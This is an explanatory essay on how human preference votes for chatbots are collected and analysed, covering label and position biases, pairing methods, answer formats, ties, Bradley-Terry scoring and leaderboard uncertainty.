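People judge the same text differently depending on who they think wrote it. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), people chose between rephrasings by humans and by AI. The AI versions got 51.2% of the votes without labels and 68.4% when the researchers falsely labelled them as human. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) found a similar but smaller shift in a test of literary style, from 55.3% to 61.5%. The 500 participants in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) rated advice about a quarter of a standard deviation higher when it was labelled as written by a human.

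*Users Favor LLM-Generated Content -- Until They Know It's AI* (Parshakov, Naidenova and colleagues, 2025) used answers to real questions on subjects from politics to programming. The researchers ran the experiment on Prolific, according to their institute HSE's summary, *How Do People Perceive AI-Generated Content?* Participants tended to prefer the AI answers until they learned the source.

All of these experiments compare AI with human authorship. In a blind comparison study both responses come from AI, so a general dislike of AI would count against both equally. A test of brand effects would put one company's name on another company's response, and the closest evidence comes from AI judges. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Gemini's preference for text labelled as Claude's rose from 11.32% to 51.35% when the labels were false.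 People may well react less strongly to labels than AI judges do.

Labels don't always matter. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), researchers labelled a persuasive chatbot as AI, and 97.8% of the people who saw the label remembered it. The label changed how warmly they felt towards the chatbot by less than 5.2 points on a 100-point scale, if at all, but most of them had probably already guessed that they were talking to software.

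Raters' beliefs about a system's ability can also affect their choices. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) showed some people a video of a self-driving car driving well and others a video of it crashing. Everyone then compared pairs of new videos in which the car drove legally, but faster in one and more cautiously in the other. People who had seen the crashes preferred the cautious driving more than people who had seen the good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and the evidence is fairly thin because the analysis covered 46 people per group, included only answers given with extreme confidence, and found no significant difference between either group and people who saw no video.

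Dandekar and colleagues also argue that people who help train a system should know how capable it is. A short cut along a cliff edge is safe only for a skilled driver, so a rater who overestimates a car's skill will reward it for taking a route it can't drive safely. In their simulations, accurate beliefs produced the best results in three of four settings. For chatbots, this is an argument against complete blinding when the votes are meant for training. A rater who knew that a model often invents references might rightly mark down a response full of them. The argument is weaker when the votes are meant for a leaderboard, because a model's rank would then depend on its reputation.

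### What still gives a model away

A rater can ask a model what it is, but the answer may be wrong. *Some models don't identify with their official name* surveyed 102 models and found that 36 gave the name of a different model at least once. DeepSeek V3 gave its name as ChatGPT, and Kimi K2.5 gave its name as Claude in reply to "hi". A false name can do more harm than a true one, because the rater then judges one model by another's reputation. Researchers can search the transcripts for model names and drop the votes from conversations that contain them.

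Style is harder to remove. Someone who uses one chatbot every day gets to know its headings, bullet points, emoji and usual opening phrases. Since about 63% of Prolific's panel use ChatGPT every week, many raters in a HUMAINE-style study could plausibly recognise it. Raters who don't recognise it might still favour it if they like the format they are used to.

The same ambiguity arises with AI judges. The eight judges in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, favoured their own responses even when the researchers hid the names. Revealing the names reduced this bias by only about 8%. The judges were probably responding to style, formatting or ways of reasoning, whether or not they recognised them as their own. Researchers could at least ask human raters to guess each model's name after voting. If the guesses were no better than chance, the researchers could rule out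 recognition as a major influence.

When responses appear word by word, their speed is another clue to which model wrote them. Speed also affects votes directly. One HUMAINE rater liked Model A because "it's faster, while providing more relevant content", and another complained about a model that was "VERY slow", according to Prolific. But Petrova and colleagues reached all 28 models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to the companies hosting them, so a busy server could make a good model seem slow.

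PRISM's raters saw each response only once it was complete, because some of its models couldn't stream text. Researchers who don't want speed to affect the vote can also hold back both responses until both are ready. Whether they should depends on the vote's purpose. People who use a chatbot do care about waiting, but votes decided by server speed don't help a developer train a model to write better answers.

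Anyone who can tell which response comes from a favoured model can also cheat on an open leaderboard by voting for that model regardless of quality, repeatedly or with automated accounts. Petrova and colleagues include gaming and undisclosed private testing among the practices that can distort rankings on open platforms. A paid panel is harder to manipulate because the researchers control who takes part and how often.

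### Left and right

Raters may also favour the response on the left, or the one they read last, so researchers randomly decide which model goes on which side. Suppose 60% of raters prefer model C to model D, and being on the left adds five percentage points to a model's share of the votes. If C is always on the left, it wins 65% of the votes. If C is on the left half the time, it wins 65% in those comparisons and 55% in the others, which averages to 60%.

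Random placement doesn't repair the individual votes. If 10% of raters always pick the left-hand response without reading anything, their votes split evenly between C and D, and C's share becomes

$$0.9 \times 60\% + 0.1 \times 50\% = 59\%$$

C still wins, by slightly less than it should. A reward model trained on these comparisons also has to learn from the meaningless votes.

The measured effects of position on human raters are small or absent. De Langis and colleagues randomised the sides in their mouse-tracking study of 1,000 pairs and found no preference for either (chi-squared = 0.29, p = 0.593). With three raters per pair, they had nearly 3,000 choices, enough that they would very likely have detected a 53 to 47 split. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual evaluation, repeated 10% of its comparisons with the options swapped, and the verdict stayed the same more than 90% of the time on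 average. The changed verdicts may not be due to position, because people also change their minds.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which describes a dataset for training reward models, reported that raters preferred the response they saw later, by a difference of 5.1%. One suggested explanation is that the later response was fresher in their minds. If 5.1% is the gap between the shares preferring the later and earlier responses, the split was only about 52.5 to 47.5. The paper contrasts this with position biases of 25% to 75% in older AI judges.

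An advantage of two or three points from being shown on the better side wouldn't be enough to put a weak model above a strong one. But neighbouring models in the middle of HUMAINE's leaderboard are almost equally likely to beat each other, so the advantage could change their order if one model kept getting that side.

It is unclear whether HUMAINE randomised which side each model appeared on. Prolific's launch post mentions "two randomised and anonymised models", which could refer to the choice of models or to their placement, and Petrova and colleagues don't mention sides. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, randomised the labels "Model A" and "Model B" for each conversation in its own blind comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5. Prolific may well have randomised the sides too, since it is easy to do. If its published votes preserve the original left-right order, anyone can check by counting how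 often each model appeared on each side.

### Which models meet

Under random pairing, every pair of models is equally likely to be compared. With 28 models there are 28 × 27 / 2 = 378 possible pairs, so each pair would have received about 63 of HUMAINE's roughly 24,000 comparisons. Many of those comparisons would have gone to pairs with an obvious winner.

A match with an obvious winner teaches researchers little. In the Bradley-Terry model, if one model has a probability $p$ of beating another, the information that a vote provides about the difference in their strengths is proportional to

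$$p(1-p)$$

The product of the two models' win probabilities is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 for a match that one side wins 90% of the time. Researchers would therefore need about 278 votes on the lopsided match to measure the difference in the models' ratings as precisely as they could with 100 votes on the even one.

Adaptive pairing collects more votes on closely matched models. HUMAINE uses a method based on TrueSkill, a rating system that Microsoft developed for matching players in online games. The method estimates each model's skill and how uncertain that estimate is, and updates both after each vote. It then picks the match whose outcome is hardest to predict, usually between two models with similar estimated skill.

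HUMAINE ran a separate tournament of this kind in each of its 22 strata. This made efficiency more important, because pairing the models evenly would have given each pair only five to seven votes per stratum. Petrova and colleagues later pooled all the comparisons to fit their ranking.

Adaptive pairing makes raw win rates misleading. The best model is mostly compared with other strong models and might win 55% of its comparisons, while a mediocre model wins 50% against mediocre opponents. The Bradley-Terry model accounts for the strength of each opponent, but someone who just counts wins in the published votes will underestimate the gap between the two models.

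Adaptive pairing also produces many close comparisons. The tie rate and how often raters agree therefore depend partly on the pairing method, and random pairing would probably make raters look more decisive. Prolific, for example, could predict a rater's choice from the conversation only about 66% of the time, which it attributes largely to pairs of similar quality, the kind that adaptive pairing selects more often.

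Superficial qualities also have more influence in close contests. Prolific finds that the share of contests decided by qualities such as length and flattery has risen from 6.6% towards 9%, and suggests this is because the field now has many similar models. If the current run still uses adaptive pairing, it is probably making this share higher than random pairing would.

A comparison can split raters 50–50 either because they all find the two responses about equally good or because half strongly prefer one and half the other. An algorithm that selects comparisons with uncertain outcomes would treat both cases the same. A developer would want to distinguish them, because in the first case either response will do, while in the second the better response depends on the user.

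### What the candidates leave out

Raters can express a preference only about differences between the responses they see, and researchers sometimes remove a difference on purpose. In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues limited responses to 50 words to remove differences in length and to keep raters from getting tired. The limit also left little room for headings and lists that might reveal which model wrote a response.

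As a result, PRISM can't show how much detail people want. In the savings example, model B's full page about ISAs and pensions would not have appeared, so raters could not have chosen it. The limit also puts models that explain things thoroughly at a disadvantage against those that are good at short answers. HUMAINE ran its models on their default settings, so its votes reflect people's taste for detail, but they don't separate it from other influences.

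Candidate responses can also be too similar by accident. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of someone who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a response that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model never writes the religious response, researchers can't learn from the votes that anyone wanted it, however many they collect.

To find out how common this problem is, the researchers had YouGov survey 15,000 people in the five countries where they later recruited raters. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses, three of which the researchers had selected to express different values. They focused on two contrasts from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study: traditional and religious values versus secular and rational ones, and "survival" values (economic and physical security) versus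 self-expression.

The models' answers varied less than people's choices, which differed widely within every country. In English, all 21 models tested leaned towards secular and self-expression values, and only 41% of the people's preference scores fell within that range. Asking the same model several times added little variety. When researchers drew four responses independently, only 15% of the sets included a traditional response and 30% included one with survival values. Increasing the randomness changed the wording more than the values.

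Community Alignment's single model instead wrote its four responses together, under an instruction to "represent diverse values", so that each response can avoid repeating a position from an earlier one. In tests, this raised the share of sets that included a traditional response from 15% to 60%, and the share that included a response with survival values from 30% to 53%. A GPT-4o judge, which had matched the researchers' own labels 80–91% of the time, classified the responses.

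The researchers then used a simulation to test whether the extra variety would help models learn different preferences. They used four common methods to steer models towards each value, and compared the results with the original models. All four methods steered the models poorly with ordinary candidates, including PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and did substantially better with the deliberately varied candidates.

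A language model supplied the preferences in this test. The simulation is good evidence that a lack of variety among the candidate responses limited the training methods, since the same methods worked much better once the candidates differed. It is weaker evidence about how much developers would gain from real votes, because people are less consistent and choose for several reasons at once. For example, someone may want a religious response to a loss but pick the secular one because it is better written.

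Deliberately varying the responses also produces only a limited range. Responses written under an instruction to vary values may not differ in accuracy or depth, so raters may have little chance to show what they think of either. Even on values, 40% of the sets in the researchers' tests still had no response with traditional values, and 47% had none with survival values.

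## Choices, ties, ratings and rankings as forms of answer

The answer format limits how much of a rater's opinion a study records. Suppose a rater reads four responses to the question about the £3,000 and would privately give B 80 out of 100, A 55, C 52 and D 20. The table shows what each format would record.

| Format | What the rater enters | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice between A and C | A | That the two were nearly equal |
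| Choice between A and C, with a tie allowed | Tie | The slight lean towards A |
| Graded choice between B and D | B is much better | How good either response is |
| Best of four | B | The order of A, C and D |
| Full ranking | B, A, C, D | The size of every gap |
| Slider | 80, 55, 52, 20 | Nothing, if the rater can place a slider that precisely |

### Forced choices, ties and strength

A forced choice produces a preference in nearly every comparison. *HelpSteer2-Preference* barred ties to discourage raters from avoiding a choice and to make them look harder at small differences. Raters chose one of six grades, from the first response being much better to the second being much better. Their only other option was to say that neither response was valid.

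Ties still arose when raters disagreed. Several people judged each pair, and the researchers averaged the three most similar answers. In 22% of cases the average rounded to zero, for example because two raters slightly preferred the first response and one slightly preferred the second. The researchers left these pairs out of training. A plain forced choice therefore needs several raters per pair to distinguish close calls from clear ones, but each HUMAINE conversation has only one rater.

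HUMAINE lets raters call a tie, but a tie can mean several things. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a tie is evidence that two AI models are about equally strong, as a draw is for chess players. They used three sets of Chatbot Arena votes, in which 30–40% were ties, and had GPT-4.1 label 3,000 of the raters' questions for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings had little effect on how often raters called a tie, except that ties were slightly rarer in the most mismatched tenth of pairs.

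This makes sense for a question such as "What is the capital of France?", which weak and strong models answer equally well. It also suggests that adaptive pairing raises HUMAINE's tie rate less than the closeness of the models would lead one to expect. (How a ranking should treat ties is a separate problem, which the next section takes up.)

In HUMAINE, only 10% of the votes for overall winner are ties, far below Arena's rate. Nobody has tested why. One possible reason is that HUMAINE's raters have to complete at least three rounds, which gives differences more time to show. Another is that they have just answered four narrower questions on which they could call a tie.

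Some people are also more willing to pick a winner than others. Petrova and colleagues found that the tie rate for overall winner was 9.7% among people aged 18 to 34 and 12.5% among those over 55. Prolific predicted ties better when it used the same rater's earlier votes. Its score rose from 0.56 to between 0.65 and 0.70, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

A plain choice also leaves out how much the difference matters. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare a response that fixes an obvious spelling mistake with one that corrects dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the better response in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally large. Suppose a developer values the medical correction at 100 and each of two style improvements at 0.2. A model with both style improvements would win two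 comparisons and lose one against a model with the medical correction, although the second model is far more valuable. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method based only on which response won can always find the model the developer would prefer.

They therefore asked five labellers how much they would pay to get the better response, and collected more than 25,000 such judgements. In one example, a labeller valued getting a proper answer instead of an error message at 6.34. In another, a labeller valued getting a slightly more formal and informative answer at 0.13. The labellers reported that naming an amount took 6–10% longer than choosing a response. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on plain choices, but this comparison favours the first model because only it had been trained on amounts. The labellers also didn't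 actually pay, so the amounts may not match what people would really pay.

Grades such as "slightly better" and "much better" are an easier way to record the strength of a preference. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a reward model trained on plain choices scored 91.5% on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better of two responses. Giving stronger preferences more weight in training raised the score to 92.7%. Using the grades instead to set a minimum gap between the two responses' rewards gave 91.5%, the same as plain choices. The grades seem to contain useful information, but the gain was small and depended on how the researchers used them.

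### What a choice among four responses implies

A full ranking of four responses contains a result for every pair:

$$\binom{4}{2} = \frac{4 \times 3}{2} = 6$$

If a rater ranks four responses B, A, C, D, then B beats the other three, A beats C and D, and C beats D. Picking B as the best would give only the first three of these six results. Ranking seems to save reading, since the rater reads four responses to produce six results, while six separate comparisons would involve reading twelve. OpenAI collected rankings for InstructGPT and split them into pairs in this way.

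The six results are not independent, though. Once a ranking puts B above A, A above C and C above D, the other three results follow. Six separate comparisons could come out in $2^6 = 64$ ways, but four responses have only $4! = 24$ possible orders. The other 40 outcomes all contain a circle, such as B beating A, A beating C and C beating B. When the responses are close, a person making separate comparisons might well produce a circle, a useful sign of uncertainty that a ranking can't record.

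Pairwise results from the same answer can also be wrong together. If a rater misreads B and wrongly picks it as the best of four, all three of B's wins over the other responses may be wrong. Suppose 1,000 raters each pick a best response and an analyst counts their picks as 3,000 independent votes. In the worst case, where each rater's three results are always all right or all wrong, the true margin of error is $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.7, times the reported one. The analyst can avoid understating the margin by treating each rater's whole answer as a single unit.

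Asking raters to pick the best of four responses, as Community Alignment does, can also mislead when some of the responses are alike. Suppose grieving people see one religious response, two similar secular ones and a fourth that nobody wants. The religious response gets 40% of the picks and each secular one gets 30%. If these picks are converted into pairwise results, the religious response beats each secular one by 40 to 30, because people who picked the other secular response aren't counted in that pair. But if everyone who picked a secular response prefers both secular responses to the religious one, each secular response would win a direct comparison by 60 to 40, which a full ranking would have shown.

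### PRISM's slider

PRISM's slider runs from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and records a score from 1 to 100 that raters don't see. Kirk and colleagues hid the number so that raters wouldn't anchor on particular values or let their scores from earlier conversations affect later ones.

The researchers give three reasons for using a slider. It encourages people to answer subjectively, it lets them express how strongly they prefer a response, and it allows ratings to be compared with rankings, since scores can be converted into rankings but not the reverse. They concede that scoring is more demanding than choosing, which adds noise to each person's answers, and that scores are harder to compare between people.

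The second drawback matters most when researchers average scores. Suppose one rater scores model C 10 points above model D, and another scores D 50 points above C. On average D leads by 20 points, although each model has one supporter. The second rater may have a stronger preference, or may just tend to move the slider further. Turning each person's scores into wins and losses removes this problem, but it discards how strong each preference was, which the slider was meant to capture.

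To rank the models, Kirk and colleagues converted the scores into wins and losses, with a tie threshold of five points. Scores of 55 for A and 52 for C would count as a tie. In HUMAINE the rater decides when two responses are too close to separate, while in PRISM the researchers decide afterwards and can try other thresholds on the same data.

Ratings on a short scale miss some preferences that direct choices show. The raters in *HelpSteer2-Preference* scored each response for helpfulness on a five-point scale before choosing between the two. When the two responses had the same helpfulness score, the raters still showed a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases.

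### Whether comparisons are more reliable than ratings

The usual argument for comparisons is that people are better at choosing between two things than at placing one thing on a scale. Smith and colleagues cite psychological research that supports this claim. The best tests of it have the same people judge the same material in both formats.

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 people on a graduate computer science course judged 720 pairs of chatbot responses, with two people judging each pair. They rated each response from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose between the two responses or said they had no preference. Dsouza and Kovatchev converted the ratings into choices and measured how often the two people judging each pair agreed.

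In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025), professional translators marked errors in one translation at a time and also chose between two translations side by side. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings, both by scoring them from 1 to 5 and by comparing them in pairs.

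The table gives the agreement between people in each study. All three measures equal 1 when agreement is perfect, but they are calculated differently, so figures can be compared only within a row.

| Study and material | Judged one at a time | Compared in pairs | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dsouza and Kovatchev, chatbot responses | 0.38 | 0.40 | Weighted kappa |
| Song and colleagues, Chinese to English | 0.218 | 0.238 | Krippendorff's alpha |
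| Song and colleagues, English to German | 0.235 | 0.240 | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Zhao and colleagues, paintings | 0.697 | 0.795 | Kendall's W |

Comparisons do better than ratings in every row, but the gap is sizeable only for the paintings. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that comparisons produce better data. When they also accounted for how much better people thought a response was, ratings did slightly better, at 0.48 against 0.43.

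The results conflict partly because the studies measure different things. Dsouza and Kovatchev, like Song and colleagues, measure whether people agree about a single pair. Zhao and colleagues measure whether experts produce the same order of 50 paintings. Each expert made 612 comparisons, so each painting appeared in about 24 of them and an occasional slip made little difference. Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons kept their advantage when the number of judgements was equalised. But an order built from many comparisons of the same items is very different from a single vote on two responses that nobody else will see. Dsouza and Kovatchev's test is more relevant to chatbot studies, and it gives little reason to think that one comparison is more reliable than two ratings.

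What raters look for may matter more than the form of their answer. Song and colleagues found the highest agreement, 0.251 for Chinese to English and 0.359 for English to German, when translators saw two translations side by side and marked the errors in both. The researchers suggest that a plain choice between translations led to lower agreement partly because each translator had to decide how to weigh accuracy against style. A plain choice cost about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time.

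People can also answer differently when they rate responses than when they choose between them. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, participants' ratings matched their choices only 60% of the time. In most of the mismatches, participants showed a preference in one format but not in the other. In about 12% of all cases, their preference was reversed.

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, found even less consistency in 500 human comparisons of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small and now very old model. Ratings and choices disagreed 59% of the time. Most of these disagreements involved a tie in one format and a winner in the other (45% of all comparisons), and only 14% of comparisons had opposite winners. Ratings produced more ties than choices (41% against 31%), but agreement was poor even allowing for this. The two formats matched 41% of the time, and unrelated answers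 with the same frequencies would have matched about 33% of the time.

The answer format can change which training method looks better. Bansal and colleagues used one reward model trained on ratings and another trained on choices to pick the best of 64 responses from Alpaca. When people judged by choosing, the choice-trained model raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points, while the rating-trained model raised it by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the increases were 4.3 points with the choice-trained model and 5.0 with the rating-trained one. A developer who trains and tests with the same format may therefore overestimate the improvement.

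Researchers who are unsure whether to ask for ratings or graded choices can collect both. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a reward model trained only on helpfulness ratings scored about the same on RewardBench (93.0%) as one trained on graded choices (92.7%). Training on the ratings first and then on the graded choices raised the score to 93.7%.

### Separate questions for separate qualities

Any of these formats can be used for one overall question or for several narrower ones. In HUMAINE, the tie rate varies widely across the five questions, from 10% for overall winner to 65% for trust, ethics and safety. On task performance, ties range from 32% in the youngest age group to 39% in the oldest, and on communication style from 17% to 20%.

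Style is easier to judge than accuracy because it is visible on the screen. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found a similar contrast when people judged how alike two responses were. The correlation between raters was 0.69 for form but only 0.45 for meaning.

The five questions may not yield five separate opinions. Prolific ran a factor analysis on the answers and found that a single factor explained 65% of the variance (a figure unrelated to the 65% of ties on trust). It calls this a halo effect, meaning that a rater's overall impression influences the answers about separate qualities. If all five answers were equally correlated, a share of 65% would imply a correlation of roughly 0.6 between any two of them, which is a lot of overlap but leaves room for separate judgements.

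Prolific also points out that 65% is close to its 66% accuracy in predicting a rater's choice, and thinks the match is probably no coincidence. This is unconvincing because the two percentages have different baselines. Guessing would predict a rater's choice correctly about 50% of the time, whereas a single factor would explain about 20% of the variance in five unrelated answers.

The overlap could also exist without any halo. A model that reasons well may also explain itself better and deserve more trust, in which case an accurate rater would choose it on all five questions. Smith and colleagues found some evidence for this when they asked which chatbot people would prefer to talk to, which sounded more human and which was more interesting. They used a separate conversation for each question, and the win rates were still similar. An impression carried over from one question to the next in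 the same questionnaire can't fully explain that similarity. When people rated one chatbot at a time and saw all three questions together, they distinguished more between the qualities. They marked about 70% of BlenderBot's responses as engaging and 70% as human, but only 44% as interesting.

The pattern of answers within each HUMAINE vote also counts against a pure halo effect. Prolific sorted the decisive votes into three groups. In about 42%, the separate answers all favoured the overall winner, except for at most one tie. In 41%, some favoured the winner and the rest were ties. In 17%, at least one answer went against the winner, as when a rater trusted A more but preferred B. The contradictions about trust cluster in conversations about health, law, relationships and religion. Careless clicking would produce some contradictions, but it wouldn't explain this clustering.

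Researchers can also derive the overall winner from the separate answers. Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) did this in *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, which compared models that write Basque using 12,890 votes from about 1,680 people. Raters judged content and language quality separately, because some of the models wrote poor Basque, and answered an overall question only if the two judgements conflicted. This saves time, but it prevents a third quality from deciding the vote. The study also gave prizes for activity, so some raters may have learned to give consistent answers to avoid the extra question.

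A strong halo effect cannot explain the 65% tie rate on trust, because raters who had a favourite would also say they trusted it more, and ties would be rare. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have become about equally safe, or that ordinary conversations may give raters too little to judge safety by.

The second explanation is more plausible, because a rater who asks for a recipe will rarely see either model do anything unethical. A tie in that case doesn't show how the models would respond to someone planning an overdose. The cluster of contradictory trust answers in health and law also fits this explanation, since raters seem to notice differences when more is at stake. The question's wording may add to the ties. It covers reliability, transparency, ethics and safety together, so a rater who finds one model more transparent and the other more cautious might reasonably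 call a tie.

About 65% of the roughly 24,000 answers on trust were ties, so raters picked a winner in only about 8,400. Petrova and colleagues recommend separate studies in which models handle sensitive topics and give high-stakes advice. If the tie rate fell sharply in such a study, the high rate here was probably due to the ordinary conversations. If it stayed near 65% even when experts found dangerous mistakes in one model's advice, raters probably couldn't recognise those mistakes.

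## Turning votes into a ranking of models

HUMAINE and Arena both build their rankings on the Bradley-Terry model, which takes only a few steps to derive.

Suppose raters prefer model A to model B in 60 of 100 decisive votes. The odds of A winning are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Now give each model a positive number, $\pi$, and assume that the odds in any comparison equal the ratio of the two numbers:

$$\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = \frac{\pi_A}{\pi_B}$$

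Odds then multiply along a chain. If the odds of A beating B are 1.5 and the odds of B beating C are 2, the odds of A beating C must be 3, a 75% chance, even if no rater ever compared A with C. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. If a model's strength is $s = \ln \pi$, the logarithm of the odds (the log-odds) is the difference between two strengths, and

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

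In the example, A is 0.41 stronger than B, B is 0.69 stronger than C, and A is therefore 1.10 stronger than C.

Real votes never fit these rules exactly, so researchers choose the strengths that make the actual votes most probable. With the best-fitting strengths, each model's expected number of wins equals its actual number. Arena converts these strengths to points on the scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A 10-point lead gives a 51.4% chance of winning, and a 100-point lead gives 64%.

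### Adding ties

The basic Bradley-Terry model does not account for ties. Arena therefore counts a decisive vote as two wins for the preferred model and a tie as one win for each model, according to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025). Researchers can also drop the ties.

How ties are counted affects the estimated gaps between models. If A wins 45 comparisons, B wins 30 and 25 are ties, A's estimated chance of winning is 60% when the ties are dropped, but 57.5% by Arena's method, which counts each tie as half a win. Arena's method probably makes models look closer than they are, because it treats a tie as evidence that two models are equally good, whereas Tang and colleagues found that ties depend more on how easy the question is.

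HUMAINE uses an extension by the statistician Roger Davidson that gives ties a probability of their own. If $h$ is model A's advantage over model B and $v$ sets how common ties are, then

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{h}}{Z}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{v}{Z}, \qquad P(B) = \frac{e^{-h}}{Z}, \qquad Z = e^{h} + e^{-h} + v$$

If $h = 0.2$ and $v = 0.22$, then $e^{0.2} = 1.221$, $e^{-0.2} = 0.819$ and $Z = 2.260$. Model A wins 54% of the time, B wins 36%, and 10% of comparisons are ties. If a tie counts as half a win, A's expected score is 0.54 + 0.05 = 0.59.

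An advantage in this formula counts twice as much as in the plain Bradley-Terry model, because the odds of A over B are $e^{h}/e^{-h} = e^{2h}$. With an advantage of 0.2, the plain formula would give A a 55% chance of winning, but A wins 60% of the decisive votes.

HUMAINE estimates a separate $v$ for each of its five questions. The chance of a tie between two equal models is $v/(2+v)$, so a $v$ of 0.22 gives about 10%, the tie rate for overall winner. The 65% tie rate on trust would require $v$ to be about 3.7. Ties become rarer only slowly as the gap between models grows. With $v = 0.22$, nearly 7% of comparisons still end in a tie at $h = 1$, where A wins 88% of decisive votes.

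### Adjusting for who voted

HUMAINE's raters belong to groups with somewhat different tastes, in proportions that differ from the population's. Petrova and colleagues therefore give each AI model a baseline strength plus adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. For a Hispanic Democrat aged 18 to 34, they add the model's three adjustments and divide the sum by $\sqrt{3}$, so that three characteristics don't have a much larger combined effect than one. The adjustments within each characteristic average zero. Because the adjustments are only added, they can't represent a taste that young Democrats share but young people and Democrats in general don't.

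Some groups provide few votes on a particular model, so their apparent preferences may be due to chance. Partial pooling reduces this problem by pulling uncertain adjustments towards zero. Prolific compares the method to a volume control because it allows large adjustments for age if the age groups clearly differ and shrinks them if they don't.

A simplified example shows the arithmetic. Suppose people over 55 seem to give a model an extra 0.3 in strength, with a standard error of 0.2, and age adjustments are typically about 0.1. The best estimate is then

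$$0.3 \times \frac{0.1^2}{0.1^2 + 0.2^2} = 0.06$$

With enough votes to cut the standard error to 0.05, the estimate would be 0.24. HUMAINE estimates the typical size from the votes, but starts from an expectation of about 0.08. Estimates for small groups will therefore stay close to those for everyone else until there is good evidence of a difference.

The last adjustment is post-stratification, which weights each group by its share of the census population. Suppose a model's age adjustments are +0.2 for the youngest group, 0 for the middle one and −0.2 for the oldest, and these groups make up 28%, 32% and 40% of the population. The weighted average is −0.024, or −0.014 after dividing by $\sqrt{3}$. Against an equal opponent, this lowers the model's expected score by about 0.6 percentage points. Weighting changes little here because the groups are similar in size. It can't correct for education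 or experience with chatbots because the formula includes neither.

### Reading the leaderboard

HUMAINE's published score is based on a hypothetical round-robin tournament in which every model meets every other once. A win earns one point and a tie half a point, so with 28 models the maximum is 27 and the average 13.5. If a model had the 0.2 advantage from the earlier example over each of its 27 opponents, it would score 15.9. Scores depend on which models take part, so a score of 20 among 28 models can't be compared with a score of 20 in the current run, which has 51.

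The votes are compatible with many slightly different sets of model strengths. Petrova and colleagues sample a large number of these sets, in proportion to how plausible each is given the votes, and calculate the whole tournament for each one. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in 95.6% of these tournaments, so its reported probability of being best is 95.6%.

The 95.6% is the probability that Gemini is the best model, not the share of raters who preferred it or the size of its lead. With enough votes, a model that won 51% of its decisive comparisons with the runner-up could have a probability of being best close to 100%. The probability is also calculated as if the statistical assumptions were correct.

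Further down the ranking, the order is much less certain. The ranges of plausible scores for Magistral Medium, Grok 4 and Grok 3 overlap closely, and Petrova and colleagues call many of the lower models statistically indistinguishable. A move from 14th to 17th may therefore not reflect any change in the model. Prolific now groups models into tiers on its newer leaderboard so that readers don't treat ranks as more precise than the data support.

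Arena publishes a range of possible ranks beside each model's position. To find a model's best possible rank, Arena counts the models whose whole confidence interval lies above that model's interval, and adds one. The worst possible rank also counts every model whose interval overlaps it. In an example released with *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's open-source ranking code, six models from OpenAI's o3 to an experimental Llama 4 Maverick are within about 12 points of each other. All six intervals overlap, so any order among them is possible by this method. Even if the 12-point gap is real, raters would prefer o3 to Maverick only about 52% of the time.

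This method is conservative, because two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between the models is statistically significant. But it's more accurate than a plain list of ranks.

### How many votes a ranking needs

Suppose raters prefer A to B in 55% of decisive votes. Researchers who want to tell this from 50% usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists, and want an 80% chance (called power) of detecting a real one. They need

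$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45}\right)^2}{(0.55 - 0.50)^2} \approx 780$$

decisive votes. A true win rate of 52.5% would take about 3,100, because halving the edge quadruples the number.

The formula assumes that votes are independent, but a rater who likes short responses may favour the same model again and again. If each rater casts ten votes and any two votes from the same rater have a correlation of 0.05, researchers must multiply the number of votes by the design effect:

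$$1 + (10 - 1) \times 0.05 = 1.45$$

They now need about 1,130 votes, from 113 people. At the same correlation, the Basque study by Sainz and colleagues, with nearly eight votes per person, would have a design effect of at least 1.33. HUMAINE's would be much closer to 1, because it averages just over two votes per person.

The real correlation is unknown. Prolific found that raters repeat their own pattern of answers across the five questions 2.7 times as often as they would by chance. For example, a rater who once trusted A more but preferred B is more likely to make the same kind of trade-off again. But a rater's past votes barely helped Prolific predict which response would win, so the correlation that matters for a ranking may be small.

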